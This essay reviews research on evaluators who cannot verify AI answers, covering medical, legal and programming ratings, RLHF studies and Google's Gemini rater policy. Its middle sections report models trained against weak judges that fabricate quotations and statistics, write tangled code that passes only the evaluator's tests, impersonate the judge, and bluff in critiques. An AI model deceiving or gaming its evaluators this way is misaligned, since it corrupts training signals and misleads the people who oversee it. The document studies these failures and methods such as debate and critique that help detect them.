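Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had physicians and laypeople rate answers to the same questions. They took 30 random posts from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and had three recent models write a concise reply to each. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one.

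However, the two groups rated different qualities. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, potential harm, and whether the advice conveyed the right urgency. The laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding, and actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps to take). The table shows the main averages.

| Rater and quality | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
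|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's replies. Laypeople trusted all the models' replies about equally, with trustworthiness ratings within 0.15 points of each other, but they rated the models differently for actionability and ease of understanding. They ranked the models for actionability in the same order as the physicians did for completeness, and for ease of understanding in the reverse order. Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as uniformly favourable, with little separation between the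 models, but that is true only of trustworthiness.

The researchers also compared physicians' and laypeople's ratings of each model's replies. The correlation between physicians' accuracy scores and lay trust was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. The correlation between logical consistency and lay trust was much higher for ChatGPT, at 0.50, but about the same for Gemini (0.45) and Claude (0.11). ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand (−0.37).

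With only 30 replies per model, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 0.47 runs from about 0.14 to 0.71, and the interval for ChatGPT's 0.03 runs from about −0.33 to 0.39, so the two models may not differ. Eight of the 45 such correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

Noisy ratings also weaken correlations. The average scores of each panel had a reliability of only about 0.5 out of 1. A standard formula gives the effect:

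observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)

The square root of 0.49 × 0.50 is 0.49, so even if lay trust followed medical accuracy perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.5. Gemini's 0.47 is close to that maximum. The correlations for the other two models are still low after this correction, but the sample is too small to say how low.

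The replies were also mostly good. Physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings of each model, so the laypeople saw few false answers that might have fooled them. Trusting all three models about equally may have been reasonable.

### Larger comparisons in medicine

Laypeople did see bad answers in an older study. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, and their combined verdicts put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public.

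In the most relevant study, 96 people each read ten questions with an answer from a doctor or from GPT-3, without knowing the source. They called 95% of the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers, which they also found harder to understand.

A lay rater's approval therefore carried very little information. If 56% of answers are accurate, the chance that an approved answer is accurate is

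0.56 × 0.95 / (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.87) = 0.58

Approval raises the probability by two percentage points. Disapproval would lower it to 33%, which is more useful, but people seldom disapproved.

The 87% figure is an imperfect false positive rate, because answers rated "low accuracy" were not always wrong. An answer with three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" fell into that group. The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. Six other physicians rated the same answers and the doctors' answers without labels, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two sets. The physicians who knew the source scored the machine's answers lower. The public's liking for GPT-3's answers may therefore have been less misguided than it appears.

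Laypeople did much better in *But it sounded confident*, published in July 2026, in which 115 people judged a chatbot's advice on chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. When the advice was accurate, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that it was, depending on the scenario. Only 27% accepted inaccurate advice about chest pain, and 22% did so for a rash. On both topics, participants were about three times as likely to accept accurate advice as inaccurate advice, compared with only 1.09 times as likely in Shekar and colleagues' experiment.

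One possible explanation is that most adults know something about these complaints, for instance that chest pain can be an emergency. If so, many of the 115 raters were at least partly qualified. They could also choose a neutral answer, as 31% did for the inaccurate advice on chest pain, while Shekar and colleagues' participants had to answer yes or no.

Less qualified raters can also choose correctly when the better answer is better in every respect. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' answers to drug-treatment questions with a chatbot's. Each preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of the 70 cases. They agreed much less about which answers contained false information (an alpha of 0.49, against 0.94 for the overall choice). The beginner found errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in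 33%, and the expert in 56%. The beginner also thought the physicians' answers were better written, so even a choice based on style would usually have been correct.

More expertise does not always make raters stricter. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease gave a mixture of human and ChatGPT answers an average of 4.32 out of 5, while other clinicians gave them 3.95. Persuasive errors can also mislead trained raters. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who assess skin conditions and found that they sometimes relied on a model's wrong answers.

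### Law and programming

In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay participants who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. The model's advice was harder to read, averaging 72 on the Lix index against 57 for the lawyers' advice. Lix scores rise with the length of sentences and words. Participants may have taken complexity as a sign of quality, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Their greater willingness to act on the model's advice also doesn't show whether that advice was worse.

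More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored models' answers both for relevance to the question, which a lay reader can usually see, and for legal correctness. The correlation between the two scores across individual answers was 0.08, so relevance would have helped lay readers little in judging correctness. Some of the models with the most relevant answers were among the least correct. No lay readers took part, so the test doesn't show how they would have chosen between answers.

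An early study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow found errors in more than half of them, according to *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026). *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a finding by Kabir and colleagues that users may prefer such answers despite the errors because they are well written. Newer models make fewer mistakes. In the evaluation for the functional programming course, OpenAI's o3-mini earned the top mark for 80% of its long answers. Programmers can also run the code, which gives even a beginner a check that patients and legal clients lack.

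### Lay readers as the intended audience

A fair objection is that these answers are meant for lay readers. A physician who already understands a condition is a poor judge of whether a patient will follow an explanation of it. In Coyne's terms, if the rating is evidence about clarity, lay readers are the qualified raters. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, gives this view some support. It finds that patients often appreciate the extra detail in models' answers, and that AI help tends to improve clarity and understanding, provided the information is accurate.

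Lay readers know whether a text feels clear to them, but they may overestimate how much they have understood. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested this with 150 Mechanical Turk workers who had no medical training. The workers read plain-language summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts, some written by people and some by GPT-4. They rated each summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. They rated GPT-4's summaries about as simple and coherent as the human ones, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones.

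A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about four percentage points more correct answers. The relationship held for all five qualities that Guo and colleagues asked about, though it was weakest for simplicity. A developer with many such ratings would learn something about comprehension, but much less than from the quiz.

The workers were poor judges of their own expertise. Some called themselves experts on a summary's topic, although the screening had excluded anyone with medical training. Only 21% of this group did well on the questions, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered the topic. Employers who look for qualified raters by asking people what they know will probably have the same problem.

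A later experiment, *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable to lay ratings. Fifty laypeople read three summaries written by experts, then three that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had personalised for them. They understood more from the personalised summaries and also rated them higher, so their ratings matched their comprehension. However, they always read the expert summaries first, and they had asked a chatbot at least three questions about each abstract before reading its personalised summary, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the summaries. Chan and colleagues also warn that personalising a summary can introduce invented content. The participants rated how faithful each summary seemed, but the researchers checked its actual faithfulness separately.

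A clear explanation of a programming error should help the reader fix the code. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), participants found error messages rewritten by a language model more readable and less demanding, but the rewritten messages did not reliably help them repair the programs.

Experts and crowdworkers differ even on tone, which might seem the safest subject for lay raters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared their ratings of supportive messages on 21 components of empathy. The median weighted kappa between the groups was 0.33, and crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 components. The experts applied formal frameworks that the crowdworkers had never studied, but it is not obvious that ratings based on those frameworks should override an ordinary reader's. A person in distress is the best judge of whether a message was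 comforting, but the crowdworkers were reading someone else's conversations, just as Shekar and colleagues' participants were only imagining themselves as patients.

The argument from the intended audience therefore applies to how a text feels to read, and partly to how well readers understand it, but not to whether it is true. The Reddit user's claim about blood thinners, for example, was clear but false. If the negative correlation for ChatGPT's replies holds up in a larger sample, training a model only on ratings of clarity would move it away from the replies that physicians considered most accurate.

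Guo and colleagues recommend making comprehension questions a standard part of human evaluation. Their questions tested what a summary said, so a reader of a false summary could still get full marks. If a specialist wrote the questions from the correct facts, a clear but false summary would score badly because its readers would repeat its errors.

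## Training against evaluators who cannot check, and ways to help them

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the answers before any rater saw them. During RLHF, the model keeps changing to earn higher ratings, so an error that raters miss becomes more common in later answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could still judge a model's answers after such training.

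### A reading task and a programming task

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 3,700 words. Its gold labels came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct choice and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

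The researchers started from small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained the models to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For QuALITY they did this twice, with different reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, the other on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers.

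APPS had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers built a substitute reward. Evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as evaluators correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

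Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then judged the reading answers. They had the passage on screen and three minutes per answer, though reading the whole passage would take about fifteen minutes. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. All the evaluators had passed a trial, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. The experiment therefore concerns raters who have the language and skills to check answers but too little time.

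| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong answers about 60% more often than before. After one of the QuALITY runs, their judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

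Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on flawed rewards, reports a drop of 1.8 points for the Chatbot Arena run. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used their full three minutes on the reading answers both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

### What the persuasive answers looked like

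One question was what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals. The correct choice was an overall improvement in the publications, and the wrong one was more money for publishers. Before training, the model argued for the wrong choice with vague reasoning about subscriptions. After training, it argued for the same choice with apparent quotations that named economists and put the gain to the British economy at $1.7 billion a year. According to Wen and colleagues, the model had fabricated this evidence. An evaluator accepted the answer, citing the statistics. Even genuine statistics about the national economy would not have shown that publishers earn more.

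The untrained model often made obvious errors, such as defending one choice at the start of an argument and the other at the end. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their fallacies were subtler.

The programs changed in a similar way. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled programs, with fewer separately named parts, so mistakes were harder to find by reading the code. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which were the kind the model had learned to pass.

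### How training enlarges an error

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why this happens. Suppose that a rater rejects wrong answers when they notice the error and approves all other answers. An approved answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. As in the earlier example of a mixed pool, training multiplies the odds of an approved answer over a rejected one by exp(1/β), set here to 10. The table shows the effect on a question the model can sometimes answer correctly and on one it can't.

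| Kind of answer | Can answer: before | Can answer: after | Cannot answer: before | Cannot answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 68.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, error unnoticed | 20% | 27.4% | 40% | 87.0% |
| Wrong, error noticed | 30% | 4.1% | 60% | 13.0% |

Training removes the errors that the rater notices. Correct answers and unnoticed errors replace them in proportion to how common each already was, because both earn the same reward. Where the model can't produce a correct answer, only unnoticed errors replace them.

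The false positive rate rises from 40% to 87% in both cases, although the model improves considerably in one and not at all in the other. The rate can therefore rise even when training is useful. A rise means that raters can't find the remaining errors, so more ratings from the same people will do little to remove them. The QuALITY and APPS results were alarming because the false positive rate rose without any improvement in correctness.

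The calculation also suggests that if raters who do not know the language notice almost no errors, they will approve right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, and the training will mostly change style.

Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded the model only for answers that were correct according to the gold labels. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the flawed rewards. The flawed rewards therefore caused much of the earlier increase in that rate.

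### A dispute about the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the original paper's code and found problems that the paper had not mentioned. The reward models for QuALITY received the question, the choices and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

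They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full passage to both Llama and the reward model, and had Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. The original decline may therefore have depended on the particular model or prompt.

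This is strong evidence that the experiment does not represent ordinary RLHF, in which developers would try to give both models the information they need. The evidence is less clear for APPS, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training, and they doubt that truncation explains most of the result. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

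In one respect, the flaw makes the experiment more relevant to raters who cannot check an answer. A reward model that sees an argument but not the passage can judge only surface features, much like a person rating an answer in a language they can't read. The shortened passages are harder to defend, because a model answering a question in Tamil may well know the correct answer even if the rater does not.

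The repaired experiment also had no human evaluators, so nobody measured how often people would accept the trained model's wrong answers. The model still got 28% of questions wrong. By the calculation above, people might accept these wrong answers more often than before, even though there were fewer of them.

The small models and short time limits are further reasons for doubt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their evaluators' ability. People with an hour per passage would surely catch more invented quotations, though few crowdworkers get that long for a comparison.

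### A later test with stronger models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in a Google DeepMind experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. The judge saw the whole problem, and the trained model was capable of learning to solve more problems. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy but kept them out of this training.

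Accuracy on new problems rose from just under 67% to about 73%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The trained model had begun to insert commentary that impersonated the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These results give some support to both sides of the earlier dispute. Training against an imperfect evaluator improved the model at first, as in the repaired QuALITY experiment, but prolonged training undid some of the improvement. Without gold labels, a developer would not have known when to stop. The particular trick of faking remarks from the judge would not fool human raters.

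Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions, the format in which developers usually collect preference data. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge chose between solutions partly on grounds other than correctness.

### Debate over a text the judge cannot see

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help such judges. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a falsehood would be easier than defending it, giving the honest side an advantage.

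QuALITY suits experiments on this idea because researchers can hide the passage from the judge. The debaters read and quote it, while the judge sees only the question and the debate. The hidden passage stands in for knowledge that a real rater lacks. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both used this design to compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer. The adviser is usually assigned the correct answer half the time (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

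Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate produced more accurate judgments in both projects than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a lone adviser. Kenton and colleagues add that in the 2023 experiments debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. By 2024, debates between stronger models were helping weaker judges, and selecting for more persuasive debaters raised the judges' accuracy. In consultancy, judges agreed with stronger advisers more often and became less accurate. An ordinary RLHF rater is closer to the judge in consultancy, because the rater reads answers that nobody has challenged.

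Two things limit what these experiments show about unqualified raters. First, software showed the judge which quotations occurred in the passage, so even a judge who had never read the story had some facts to rely on. A crowdworker assessing a claim about drug interactions has nothing comparable. Second, the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge reason about it.

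### Debate on subjects the judge does not know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied judges who lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to a text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

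The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept false statements about how governments regulated them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% after. With a lone adviser, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

The improvement is substantial, but guessing would score 50%, so a judge who has read a debate is still a poor source of labels. A weighted vote among judges did better. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them, which is still far below what a developer would want from a specialist.

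*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Human judges became 6.9% more accurate after a debate and 1.3% less accurate after hearing one adviser.

Model judges gave mixed results. In one setting that Carro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain from a debate than the human judges did.

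### Written critiques

A full debate may be unnecessary. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw a model's written critique of it than they did unaided. Later work extended this to errors in computer programs, but the critiques sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

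Elasky and colleagues tested whether critiques help model judges evaluate solutions to programming and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five debater-judge pairings, judges were significantly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones when they heard from the critic as well as the proposer. The critiques lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points without making judges reject many more correct solutions. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

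The other two pairings showed no benefit. In these, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the paper says, but both conditions seem plausible for human raters too. A rater who knows no chemistry may be unable to check even an excellent critic's objections. The rater then has to decide whether to trust the critic, which is no easier than deciding whether to trust the answer.

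A trained critic can also learn to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this. The best accuracy was then 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy held up as training continued.

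The researchers also weakened the judge until it probably could not solve the problems by itself, which made it more like an unqualified rater. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, claiming that the other model had misread the question, and putting its accusations in bold and capitals. This easily swayed the judge. Letting the other model reply helped the judge considerably, although the replies also used bold type and capitals. No people judged these exchanges, so it is unknown whether such bluffs would fool human raters.

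### Judging a language the rater cannot read

None of the debate experiments described here had people judge text in a language they did not know. In the closest test, *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers in the United States saw English sentences about COVID-19 with machine translations into Spanish. On average, they rated their own Spanish at 1.83 out of 5. They had to decide whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by someone bilingual. Half of the 20 translations were safe, according to a majority of five bilingual annotators.

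Each participant decided first without help and then with one of four aids. A guess would be right half the time.

| Aid | Accuracy with the aid | Right decisions changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Likely errors highlighted in the Spanish text | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% |

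The question table helped most. It gave participants two sets of English answers and marked where they differed. Ki and colleagues report a gain of 16.1% for participants who used it, which implies that their unaided accuracy was about 60% if the gain is in percentage points, or 66% if it is relative. Highlighting produced no significant gain, probably because it pointed to words that participants could not read. Participants found the written assessment, which resembled a critique, as helpful as the question table, but it misled them more often.

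So the better aids let participants judge English instead of Spanish. Even with these aids, participants were generally better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones, and catching bad ones matters more for preference data.

This approach would be harder to use for rating chatbots because a chatbot's answer, unlike a translation, has no original to compare it with. A rater who can't read Tamil could check the facts in a Tamil answer by reading an English translation, but the translation program may smooth over clumsy or rude wording or introduce mistakes. According to earlier work cited in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), people tend to judge a translation's overall quality by its fluency. A fluent English translation could therefore give a bad answer an undeserved advantage.

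### What a test set for these methods needs

To learn whether debates or critiques help raters find errors, researchers need answers whose errors are already known. They need to know what is wrong with each answer, not just that it is wrong, because a judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets in which specialists checked the reasoning and usually recorded where or how it failed. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban.

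The errors have to be hard for a non-specialist to find. Recchia and colleagues asked experts, most with doctorates, to revise flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions until the solutions could fool someone with limited training in the subject, even if that person had time to search the internet. Wu and Aji's planted errors were far easier to spot. For their medical set, Recchia and colleagues chose 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly.

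The specialists also need time. Clinicians took a median of 29 minutes per medical question, ten times as long as evaluators had for a QuALITY passage. Even so, for 97 of the 319 questions, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer, and the researchers marked those questions as unreliable.

On the remaining questions, a single clinician's verdicts were right 57.7% of the time, with a false positive rate of 56%. The clinician identified the actual flaw in only 34% of the wrong solutions tested. These questions were unusually hard, but the result is a reason not to treat one qualified rater's verdict as a gold label.

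Identifying the flaw in an answer is a stricter test than rejecting the answer. Specialists found problems in 323 of 648 explanations in which a model had correctly stated whether a programming solution worked. A judge who trusted a critic giving these explanations would have reached the right verdict, but often for faulty reasons.

The Lojban set comes closest to testing a rater who does not know the language. Each question pairs a grammatical sentence with a scrambled one and includes model-written arguments for each choice. Experienced Lojban speakers marked every sentence of the arguments as sound or flawed. An expert reproduced these labels with 92% accuracy and named the flaw in 87% of the flawed sentences. This was well ahead of every model tested, the newest of which dated from early 2025. Recchia and colleagues did not test people who know no Lojban, with or without a critic to help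 them.

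## Google's rule that Gemini raters may not skip

Until December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models could skip answers they were unable to check. That month, the news site TechCrunch saw internal guidance withdrawing this option.

The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Under the old guidelines, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were to skip the task. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the new guidelines read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if essential information was missing, such as the whole response, or if it contained harmful content that required a special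 consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

One contractor objected in internal correspondence that the point of skipping had been to increase accuracy by "giving it to someone better".

Google's spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reprinted her statement, in which she added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help Google measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget that the change should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood. It pointed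 to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week to test whether answers accurately reflect the material supplied with the question.

This is partly persuasive, because a rater who knows nothing about cardiology can still see that an answer is badly laid out or ignores half the question. But that rating is useful only if the form has separate fields for layout and correctness, or if Google gives less weight to the overall verdict. FACTS Grounding doesn't supply the missing check on correctness either, because it tests answers against a supplied document, and most people who ask a chatbot about their heart don't provide one.

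Google's claim that ratings don't directly affect the algorithms doesn't rule out harm from poor ratings. If Google uses ratings to compare two versions of Gemini, and raters favour the more fluent one, Google may release the worse version without training on any ratings. Google repeated the claim in 2025, in a statement to the *Guardian* that Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes. A rater in the same story had worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster, and described the work as editing. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, profiles another GlobalLogic worker, Ricardo Levario, who often rewrote answers and drafted instructions used to train Google's products. Some of this workforce's output was therefore used in training, though Google's statement was only about ratings.

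### Who else could have rated the prompts

Google hasn't said what it did with the notes. It might have sent those prompts to a specialist, kept only the ratings for style, or counted the ratings like any others. It also hasn't said how often raters used to skip prompts or how many people rated each one.

The contractor's objection depends on someone better having been available. GlobalLogic did employ "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate. According to Fraizer, they did the same kind of work as generalists but earned $20 or more an hour, compared with a generalist's starting wage of $16. A rater with a PhD gave a similar account in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, saying that the employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but that people with and without doctorates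 ended up on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues report that Nvidia, by contrast, chose raters for a relevant degree, software experience or fluency.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe the change to Google's rule and mention no reversal. They surveyed 160 US data workers at 28 companies between April and July 2025, and report that 87% were regularly assigned tasks they were not adequately trained for. "Regularly" overstates this, because the figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". Forty-six percent received such tasks several times a week or more. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Inadequate training is also not quite the same as not knowing the subject.

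The survey also gives employers a reason to restrict skipping. Among workers with a target time per task, more than 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the target was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. An employer who sees only the skip therefore cannot tell whether the worker lacked the knowledge or the time to do the task.

*Google terminates 200 AI contractors* (Tom's Hardware) reports that about 200 contractors on Google's AI projects had lost their jobs by mid-September 2025, most of them at GlobalLogic. Many were super raters. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that a generalist rater complained of "more demanding" projects without a meaningful raise, and that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was developing AI to automate the rating. If GlobalLogic did not replace the specialists, a prompt that one rater skipped would have been less likely to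 reach someone qualified.

### What skipping costs

Suppose three people from the earlier mixed pool see each prompt. Qualified raters pick the correct answer 90% of the time and unqualified raters 30%. If everyone must rate, every prompt gets a label. If unqualified raters skip, each remaining rating has a 90% chance of being correct, but the chance that nobody rates a prompt is (1 − c)³, where c is the qualified share of the pool.

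| Share qualified (c) | Everyone rates: majority picks the correct answer | Unqualified raters skip: nobody rates the prompt | People needed, on average, to find one qualified rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 86% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 51% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 73% | 6% | 1.7 |

For the prompts in the top two rows, developers have to choose between a label that is usually wrong and a good chance of no label. The advantage of a missing label is that developers can see it is missing and look for a specialist. But if they drop the unrated prompts instead, the model gets no feedback on difficult subjects, and any average score describes the easier prompts, which makes the model look better than it is.

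Raters also have to recognise their own limits, and some won't. If a share s of the unqualified raters skip, the share of qualified raters among those who answer is

c / [c + (1 − c)(1 − s)]

With c = 0.2 and s = 0.5, this comes to one third, the break-even point in the earlier example. So in this pool, skipping puts the correct answer ahead only if more than half of the unqualified raters admit they can't judge. In the study by Guo and colleagues, some readers without medical training called themselves experts.

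Asking raters for a note could in principle work better than letting them skip. If a developer discards the overall verdict from every rating with a note but keeps the scores for layout and tone, it gets the benefits of skipping plus some usable data on style. It also learns which subjects need specialists. If it ignores the notes, informed and uninformed verdicts are mixed together again. The new rule could have been an improvement or a serious mistake, depending on how Google uses the notes, which it has not described. Even if Google discards those verdicts, raters would have to add the note honestly and judge the layout without letting it influence their view of the facts.

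Evidence from ordinary annotation suggests that when people may skip, hard items get fewer labels, but most people still label them. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, a November 2026 paper, uses 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people had sorted into product categories, with permission to abstain. They gave a label 97.2% of the time for the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a classifier, and 82.7% of the time for the hardest tenth. Individual response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. The paper doesn't show whether the people who answered were right, because its analysis replaced their labels with the benchmark's own. Sorting complaints also takes much less expertise than checking an answer about cardiology.

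### Ratings without an opinion

As the mixed pool showed, forced ratings would do limited damage if raters with no basis for a choice picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues provide some evidence on whether they do. They use the term *non-attitude* for an answer from someone who has no opinion to report. The term comes from a 1964 study of public opinion by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related.

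The researchers looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, the feedback collection that includes the question about South Africa's president. They selected 44 cases in which the same rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. One rater had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, though it is hard to say what score a greeting deserves. Because the researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

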